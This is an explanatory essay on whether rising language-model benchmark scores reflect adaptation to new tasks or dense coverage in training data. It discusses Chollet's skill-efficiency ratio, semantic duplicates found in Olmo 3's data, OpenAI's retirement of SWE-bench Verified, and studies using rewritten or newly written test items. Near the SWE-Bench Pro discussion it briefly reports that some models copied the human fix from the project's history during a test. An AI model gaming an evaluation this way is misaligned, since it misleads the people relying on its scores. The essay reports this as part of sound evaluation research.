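# Do benchmark gains in language models show adaptation to new tasks or coverage of training data?

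## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text piece by piece. Developers and outside testers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks exist for factual knowledge, mathematics, programming and puzzles. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues note in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) that scores have risen so quickly that even smaller models are now near the ceiling on some of them. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores show.

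Suppose two models each solve 80 of the 100 logic puzzles in a benchmark. The developers of one trained it on several thousand puzzles with the same layout and the same kinds of clue, while the other model had ten examples. The score doesn't show which model had more practice, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the models on a kind of puzzle that is new to both.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar case with two students in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the 100-hour student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that language models resemble the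 10,000-hour student. Patel raised the complication that a model's early training on general text may already contain the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. The same doubt applies to the puzzle model with ten examples, since its training data may already have included hundreds of similar puzzles from the web.

Rising benchmark scores have two possible explanations, coverage and adaptation. A model's training distribution is the range of material and tasks it trained on, and how often each occurs. Coverage is how densely that distribution samples the tasks a benchmark draws on. When coverage is dense, nearly every test item closely resembles something in training. Adaptation is using the little information available at test time to work out how to do a task unlike those in training.

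### How models get their training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout an enormous corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to improve the predictions. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. A base model can therefore have had plenty of practice on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test before its developers begin the next stage, post-training.

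Post-training shapes how the base model answers and solves tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues used both and then added reinforcement learning. From the same base, they made one variant that writes out long reasoning before it answers and another that answers directly. The reasoning variant improved at each of the three stages.

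Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, needs no example answers. The model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing it with the known answer. A correct attempt gets a fixed reward and any other gets zero. The training algorithm then makes whatever led to the reward more likely. In common versions of the method, the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves, because these versions compare attempts with different outcomes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called the method the new major stage of training in 2025 and observed that models trained with it develop strategies that look to people like reasoning.

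The method needs only problems and checkers, so a laboratory can increase coverage by buying them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training environments for them. An environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program in which the task is to build a certain table, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. Demand began with mathematics and coding and has since spread to office work such as expense reports and customer records. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Sutskever suspected that the people who choose these environments take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the benchmarks on which they want a new model to look good.

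Generating tasks automatically can be far cheaper than making them by hand. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 458,752 tasks in which a model must use software tools, and trained 849 models on different mixtures of them. As the amount of data grew, adding variety in the tools and databases improved performance more than adding tasks did. This approach deliberately broadens coverage, but the result does not clearly favour the coverage account. Variety could help because it fills gaps in the training data, or because it pushes a model towards methods that work for tools it has never used.

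### Chollet's argument about skill and intelligence

The best-known argument that scores alone cannot settle this question comes from AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". Chollet argued that, given enough training data or enough knowledge built in by hand, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a task and remain useless at everything else, as chess programs do. A high score may then reflect the developer's effort and the amount of training data more than any ability of the system. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to its initial knowledge and experience.

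Chollet defined the three quantities involved using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The definitions start from the shortest program that does a task at the required level of skill.

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before it starts to learn the task.
- Experience is the share that the system picks up from its training on the task, counting only what is both relevant and new to it.
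- Generalization difficulty is the share still missing from the shortest program that handles the training examples. It is zero if a solution to the training examples also solves the test.

Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, and weights each task by its importance. At its core, for a single task, is a ratio:

efficiency = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

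As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose both puzzle models begin with priors of 0.2. The heavily drilled model gains another 0.7 from thousands of practice puzzles and has 0.1 left to work out at the test, so its efficiency is 0.1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11. The other model gains 0.2 from ten examples and has 0.6 left to work out, so its efficiency is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second model is more than 13 times as efficient, even though both have the same benchmark score.

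Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The ratio is more useful as a list of what a test must hold fixed before its scores mean much, and Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzle test along those lines. The ratio also accounts for Patel's point about free practice. Pretraining can count as experience or, when a finished base model is given a new task, as part of the model's priors. Either way it goes into the denominator, so a model with vast pretraining has to achieve more to count as efficient.

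This may or may not define intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, includes the objection that the sprawling everyday notion is unlikely to reduce to efficiency in acquiring skill, but also the concession that such efficiency is surely one form intelligence takes. The concession is enough here, because the two puzzle models differ in something the benchmark doesn't measure, whatever we call it.

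Chollet also distinguished adaptation to tasks that are new only to the system from a stricter sense, in which the tasks are new to its developers too. A developer who knows that a test consists of grid puzzles can prepare a model for them, even though the model has never encountered the test items. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) described a training cycle that does this. A model writes new tasks of the desired kind and solves them, a checker discards the wrong solutions, the developers train on the remaining reasoning, and the cycle repeats. After millions of tasks, the model may have little or nothing left to adapt to at test time.

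### Why "out-of-distribution" is a matter of degree

Researchers call a task out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training material. With today's models, this is rarely a yes-or-no matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) lists three ways a test can differ from training: the task, the length of the problem, and the format of the question. A long multiplication problem in an ordinary layout is familiar in task and format but may be unfamiliar in length. An earlier survey of 449 papers, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), sorts generalisation experiments along five axes.

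Models appear to become gradually less likely to solve a problem the further it lies from their training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a controlled study of models that write programs, measured the distance from each test problem to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Among problems outside the main training distribution, those the models solved were on average closer to the training data than those they failed. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 adds that it also matters how hard the developers have optimised the model for neighbouring kinds of task. Two tasks equally far from the training data may then differ in difficulty because the developers optimised the model heavily for tasks similar to one of them.

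Researchers can control the distance exactly only if they build the training set themselves, so they can't do it with a commercial model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain practically no spelling mistakes, then inserted one typo into each of a chosen percentage of words in the test text. Raising the percentage moves the test text further from the training data.

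Outsiders face several obstacles there, and the most obvious is secrecy. Ettinger and colleagues pointed out that the leading open studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards all used models whose developers had not disclosed the pretraining data, and Barber and Denain found that the market for training environments was largely hidden from the public. Another obstacle is that models are trained in several phases, which makes the meaning of "in distribution" ambiguous, according to *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on automatically detecting unfamiliar inputs. For example, a task may be rare in pretraining but common in post-training.

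Even when the training data is open, comparing a model's output with a whole pretraining corpus is computationally hard, as Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues explain in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2025). They managed it for a family of small models by adapting search-engine methods. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and preparing that much text for the search took about two days on eight high-end processors. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a training example covers a test item. An example can help a model learn the solution without sharing any phrasing with the test item, and one that looks very similar can be of no use.

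### What each account predicts

Researchers cannot measure the distance directly, so they usually change the test, or the preparation for it, and see how this affects the scores. Five such changes recur in the literature. The table shows what each account, in its pure form, predicts for each change.

| Change | If coverage produces the score | If adaptation produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items: the same problem in new words or with new numbers | The score drops, most of all where the original text was in the training data | The score holds |
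| Fresh items: problems of the same kind, written after training ended | The score drops if the model had memorised items, and holds if training covered the kind densely | The score holds |
| Equal practice: every model trains on the same examples of the task before the test | Most of the gap between models closes | A gap remains, because some models make more of the same practice |
| Invented environments: games or worlds with unpublished rules | The score is very low until developers train on lookalikes | The score is good at first contact, after few attempts |
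| Unsolved problems: questions to which nobody knows the answer | Successes stay close to published methods | Some successes need steps that the literature lacks |

These tests differ in how well they separate the two accounts. A drop on reworded items is informative, but a steady score is weak evidence for adaptation because, as shash42 points out, current models can handle phrasings and misspellings they have never encountered. Fresh items have the same weakness, though less obviously, because training data can already cover new items of a familiar kind. If that coverage is dense enough, both accounts predict a steady score. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on near copies of half the items in a benchmark, scores could rise on the other half too, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change.

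If a gap between models persists after equal practice, the stronger model may be better at learning, or it may have had richer pretraining on the background knowledge that the task needs. Invented environments come closest to Chollet's demand that the task be new to developers as well, but a low score can have causes unrelated to the model's ability to adapt, such as a poor harness (the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test). These environments also become less novel once examples are public. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem cannot have copied the answer from its training data, but it is harder to judge how far the solution lies from published methods, and that usually takes a specialist. Comparing a model's scores across many benchmarks does not resolve these difficulties, because broad coverage and a broad ability to adapt could each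 produce the shared pattern that psychologists call a general factor.

A single score can reflect both coverage and adaptation. If a model solves 80 puzzles, 50 might have close relatives in its training data and 30 might not. Both can also occur within a single puzzle, when a model recalls a standard method and alters it to fit. Proponents of the coverage account mostly accept this. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesize that better results on reasoning benchmarks "partly" reflect near copies of test items in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that dense sampling of the task space has inflated scores on its own earlier tests, but it also holds that models trained to reason can adapt to tasks further from their training than older models could, provided that their training covered the domain well. On that view, coverage and adaptation are hard to separate even in principle,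 because how far a model can adapt depends on how much its training covered.

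## Test items and near copies of them in the training data

Training data covers a benchmark most fully when it contains the test items themselves. Researchers call this contamination, and they also use the term for training material equivalent to a test item. Developers can contaminate training data without intending to cheat, because they collect pretraining text from the web, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers.

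### From exact copies to the same problem in disguise

Suppose a benchmark contains this problem: "A farmer has 30 animals, all hens and goats. Together they have 86 legs. How many goats are there?" Thirty hens would have 60 legs, and replacing a hen with a goat adds two, so the 26 extra legs mean there are 13 goats.

If a page in the training data contains the problem word for word, a program can find it by matching word sequences. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it checked GPT-3 for contamination, and for shared runs of 50 characters with GPT-4. The farmer problem has 19 words, so it contains seven runs of 13, and an exact copy matches all of them. This search takes little enough computation to run on a very large corpus, but slight rewording is enough to make it miss a copy.

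Someone might have posted the problem as "On a farm there are 30 hens and goats altogether. If you count 86 legs, what is the number of goats?" The longest run of words that this paraphrase shares with the original is "hens and goats". To find it, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

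cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator cancels the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

The training data might instead contain a problem with a different story but the same calculation: "A garage holds 30 vehicles, some of them motorcycles and the rest cars. If there are 86 wheels, how many cars does it hold?" Spiesberger and colleagues count both the paraphrase and the garage problem as semantic duplicates, because learning to solve either is enough to solve the test item. They also count more general problems, such as one that asks how many goats there are among n animals with L legs, where the answer is (L − 2n) ÷ 2.

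Embeddings are less reliable for disguised problems. "A farmer has 30 goats and sells 13. How many are left?" could easily rank above the garage problem because it mentions a farmer and goats, even though it doesn't help with the question about legs. A person or a language model therefore has to compare each candidate with the test item and decide whether it is a duplicate. This check covers only the pairs that the embedding search ranked highly, so it misses any duplicate that ranked too low.

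### What the search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues ran such a search on Olmo 3's training data. The post-training data contained about 2 million example prompts, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. They chose four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), CodeForces (programming competition problems), MuSR (murder mysteries in which the model must pick the culprit) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took training texts from the top 0.1% by cosine similarity and had a language model judge 100 of them per dataset. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first one flagged.

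Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method. When only the single closest text was checked, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4%. The search found no duplicates of MuSR items. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

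Standard filters would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the pairs they had confirmed. The best one, a 50-character match, removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

These figures depend on the judge, which the team checked against 190 items they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore treat their prevalence figures as lower bounds. The share of items with at least one duplicate is less certain to be a lower bound, because each item went through hundreds of comparisons and a single false alarm is enough to count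 it. However, the judge's false alarms on CodeForces all came from training problems that solved part of the test problem. The criterion for a duplicate is also broad, because a training problem counts if it supplies the key insight. The 75.9% is therefore better understood as the share of CodeForces problems for which the training data contained substantial help.

### What fine-tuning on duplicates does to scores

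To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items of both. They used language models to generate the duplicates. For MuSR, they wrote new stories with the same underlying logic. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the exercises and produced alternative solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step reasoning in the training answers.

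For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo's training data whose embeddings were most similar to the benchmark's. They also tested whether any gain carried over to a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where the team tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows results for the kind that scored highest on the practised half.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
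|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: practised half / other half | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates: practised half / other half | 87.5 / 87.9 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Related benchmark: before / after semantic duplicates | 28.3 / 29.8 | 50.1 / 49.3 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

The most striking result is on MuSR, where accuracy on the half of the mysteries that the model had not practised rose by about 22 points, as much as on the half it had, while scores on the related benchmark hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Memory for particular answers cannot explain the equal gains. The model seems to have learned how this kind of mystery works, much as it might from practising similar mysteries that are not in the benchmark.

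The evidence that the gains do not extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, the benchmark related to MuSR, where guessing would score 24%. The test is so hard for the model that a real improvement might not show. ZebraLogic was compared with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to logic grids or to ARC-AGI. The best match of the three is HumanEval, which, like MBPP, is a set of Python exercises. The model already scored 55% on HumanEval, and its score rose by almost 12 points after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. Training on exact copies produced no such gain. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, an earlier version of the paper, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) suggested that the set of duplicates was varied enough to require some generalization.

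The comparison with merely similar texts is also limited. On MuSR, the closest texts in the training data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so they weren't very similar. On MBPP, the closest texts were similar, but the 4.8-point advantage of semantic duplicates on the unpractised half is about the size of the statistical error. ZebraLogic adds little evidence, because semantic duplicates barely helped there, and the version with all three alterations lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The model had also already trained on about half of the puzzles.

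These experiments trained the model on little besides duplicates, which is far from normal practice, so the team ran another with a more realistic proportion. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were true duplicates, which works out to about 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). The team took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained on the ordinary examples alone, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The abstract of the earlier version gave a difference of 13 to 19 points.

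For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The two Qwen results are more reliable. But the rate of duplicates is realistic only for a benchmark whose tasks are as common as beginner's Python exercises. The team took the rate from MBPP and applied it to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. At that rate, one training example in 20 is a murder mystery of the kind MuSR uses.

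### Overlap in vocabulary

A training corpus can resemble a benchmark without containing anything close to a copy of its items. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, reduced the resemblance to something very simple, namely how often each word occurs. Their measure is the cross-entropy between the benchmark's word frequencies and the corpus's:

H = −Σ P_benchmark(w) × log₂ P_corpus(w)

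The sum runs over all words w, and P is a word's share of all the words in the benchmark or the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 of the corpus's words contributes 10 bits, and one that makes up about one in a million contributes 20, each weighted by how often it appears in the benchmark. H goes up if a word such as "goats" is frequent in the benchmark and rare in the corpus, so a lower H means a closer match between the two.

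Chung and Kim trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on samples of 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens from four public corpora, and tested them on ten benchmarks without further training. The corpus with the lowest H generally produced the best score. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, H was 11.19 for the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu and 11.65 for the general web text of C4. The model scored 65.9% when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 54.6% when trained on C4. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, C4 had the lower H and the higher score, 41.3% against 40.2% for FineWeb-Edu. This reversal counts against the idea that one corpus is simply better than the other. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options, the same models scored between 23% and 26%, which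 is about what guessing would give, so their ranking there means little.

Educational pages use the words of school science and also teach it, so the correlation doesn't show whether shared words, shared subject matter or something else raises the score. H also cannot explain why more data helps. When Chung and Kim increased their FineWeb-Edu sample from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens, H on ARC Easy stayed at 11.19, but their smallest model's score rose from 57.0% to 62.4%. They attribute the gain to the model encountering each word more times, but a larger sample also contains more of everything else.

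In a later revision, they ran an experiment to test whether the correlation was causal. From a single corpus, they kept the 20% of documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks, and compared models trained on 70 billion tokens of these with models trained on a random selection. With FineWeb-Edu, the average score on the seven benchmarks rose from 59.1% to 61.9% for the smaller model and from 62.8% to 64.6% for the larger one. On four benchmarks not used for the selection, scores changed by less than a point. So choosing documents by their vocabulary raises scores, mainly on the targeted benchmarks. The gain may come from the documents' subjects rather than the words themselves, since a filter that picks documents with the right words also picks documents on the right subjects.

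Copied test items are not the main reason either. Chung and Kim looked for shared runs of 13 words and found them in under 0.3% of the items for nine of 12 benchmarks. They also removed the documents this search flagged from another corpus, DCLM, and retrained the smaller model, which kept 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain. But 13-word matching is one of the filters that missed at least 90% of the semantic duplicates in Olmo's data, so reworded items could account for some of the remaining gain. The measure also fails to rank corpora correctly for arithmetic and grammar tests, and nearly all the experiments concern base models, so they provide little evidence about the reasoning benchmarks on which developers of current models compete.

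### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was model developers' standard test of how well models repair real software. Its 500 tasks come from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after software developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and discarded the unsound ones. OpenAI abandoned the set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

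OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

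These are percentages of the 138 audited tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, a news report, applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500, and there may be few more among the tasks that o3 could solve reliably. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%.

Exposure to test items during training raises scores, unlike faulty tests, which lower them. OpenAI first suspected exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's release history, so the example does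 not prove that it had trained on the task itself.

OpenAI found more direct evidence in a second check. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have remembered. All three models reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the task in some cases. Gemini recited details of the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to its tasks in training. The recitations establish that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

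By September 2026, Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carried the label "Flawed" at the top. Epoch AI had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. The page also describes influences on the score that are unrelated to training data. Epoch AI deletes each project's history after the problem report, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix during the test. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits in February 2026.

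Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions to 95 of the tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many solutions that pass the tests.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases. Within five months it had audited that benchmark too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. One task description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Reviewers working with AI agents flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and five software developers flagged 34.1%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4%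 of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the total. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. Some models had also copied the fix from the project's history during the test, which inflates a score even if the training data is not contaminated.

### Why contamination does not reveal its share of the score

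A duplicate raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed the item. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and 50 of the 100 have duplicates in its training data. If the duplicates raised its chance of solving each of those 50 by an average of 40 percentage points, they added 20 points to the score. If the model would have solved the same problems without them, they added nothing. A search for duplicates would find the same 50 in both cases, so it can't show how much they raised the score.

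Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP exercise, yet the model solved fewer than half of the exercises before the extra fine-tuning. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 18% after supervised fine-tuning to 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the preference data, so they credit the first increase to better logical reasoning. The reinforcement learning data contained copies of about half the test set, but that stage added only 4.5 points. The researchers think these points probably came from training directly on the puzzles, though reinforcement learning on other problems may have contributed.

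Comparing a model's scores on items with and without duplicates would expose gross inflation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. But the difference between the two scores can overstate or understate the effect of contamination. Easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates, so a model could do better on the exposed items simply because they are easier. The difference understates the effect if, through shallow generalization, training on duplicates also improves performance on the benchmark's other items, as it did on MuSR, because the score on the cleaner subset is then inflated too.

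The direct way to measure the effect is to train the same model twice, with and without the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues could do this when fine-tuning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model this way, so they change the test items instead.

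## Rewritten and newly written test items

Researchers rewrite test items in two ways. They change surface details but keep the solution, or they change a rule so that the usual answer is wrong. They also write new items after the training data cutoff.

If the farmer has 40 animals with 110 legs instead of 30 with 86, the problem takes the same steps to solve, but the answer changes from 13 goats to 15. A model that had only memorised "13" would fail. If scores drop across many such rewrites, part of the original score depended on the original wording or numbers. A steady score rules out that dependence, but the model may still have been trained on similar problems.

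Now suppose the hens on this farm have three legs, and 30 animals have 100 legs. The usual calculation gives 20 goats, but the correct answer is 10. The best-known test of this kind is addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second digit from the right counts nines. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example 27 + 62. In base nine, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 62 means 56. Their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base nine. A model that answers 89 has used the base-ten procedure, so this mistake is more informative than wrong answers in general.

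In base-nine arithmetic, the prompt states the rule and the model only has to apply it. *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on arithmetic with altered rules, found that they applied stated rules well but struggled to infer rules from examples. Several rules can fit the same examples, though, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

A model cannot have memorised new test items. If it scores lower on them than on equally difficult published items, exposure to the published ones probably inflated its score. *EternalMath* (2026) draws problems from newly published mathematics papers and splits them at December 2025, when the training data of several recent models ended. Problems from before and after that date come from the same process, which makes them easier to compare.

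All three designs share a weakness: the new items may be harder than the old ones. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), annotators made simple rewrites of competition problems, mostly by changing numbers. They also made hard rewrites that the original solution could not solve, often by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force. A model that does badly on the hard rewrites may still be using the old method, or it may be worse at harder algebra. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can give both versions to people, or to a model that cannot have trained on the originals. They can also test one model before and after extra training, since the items are equally hard both times.

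### How large a gap has to be

Even if the new items are exactly as hard, two scores will differ somewhat by chance. For scores p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of n₁ and n₂ items, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 original items and 87% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.00009 + 0.000113), or 1.4 percentage points, so the 3-point gap is about two standard errors. Chance produces a gap at least that large in roughly one comparison in 20. If the model instead scores 90% and 80% on 30 items each, the standard error is 9.1 points. The 10-point gap is larger but only about one standard error, and chance produces one at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

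Rewritten items allow a more sensitive comparison because each one can be paired with its original. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, the model solves only the original in 50 cases and only the rewrite in 20. The gap is again 3 points, but the standard error is now about √(50 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors.

Extra attempts at a problem and extra versions of it are less informative than they seem. Running a model 16 times on 30 problems averages out its luck on each problem, but there are still only 30 problems. Likewise, 50 versions each of 100 problems give less information than 5,000 unrelated problems.

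### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks. The changed tasks included addition in bases other than ten, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and Python with list positions counted from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse under the changed rules, although usually better than guessing. The team also checked whether the models understood each new rule by asking much simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base nine. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly.

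Wu and colleagues found that the models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. The coverage account predicts this result, and difficulty does not easily explain it. But performance under the usual rules and the changed ones was correlated, so they concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist. They conceded that the changed tasks may be harder, because sums in base 9 have more digits on average and musicians often transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key.

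Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took more care to match difficulty in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the number of solution steps and the size of the answers in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems from 2021. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

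Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it at almost every size. With this many items, most scores have a standard error of between one and two points, so chance does not explain the largest drops. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised answers accounted for only a small part of its score.

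In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the model's range on the new versions, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. However, all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, most models would have scored higher on them.

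The paper also emphasized that scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Chance could account for most of this variation. Across 50 sets of 100 problems, a model with an 85% chance of solving each problem would typically score about 16 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are consistently easier than others.

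### Rewritten problems on recent models

GSM8K is old and easy for current models, but rewriting its problems still lowers their scores. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) used language models to give each problem a new story with the same calculation and answer. A problem about a spreading plague could become one about a rumour. Human reviewers checked every rewrite. The team also wrote new stories for problems from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, an earlier set that alters problems in several ways, including by adding irrelevant sentences. They tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows the drop in accuracy from GSM8K, in percentage points, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort.

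| Change to the problems | Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic (new names and numbers) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| GSM-Plus (several kinds of change) | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 | 9.1 | 18.4 |

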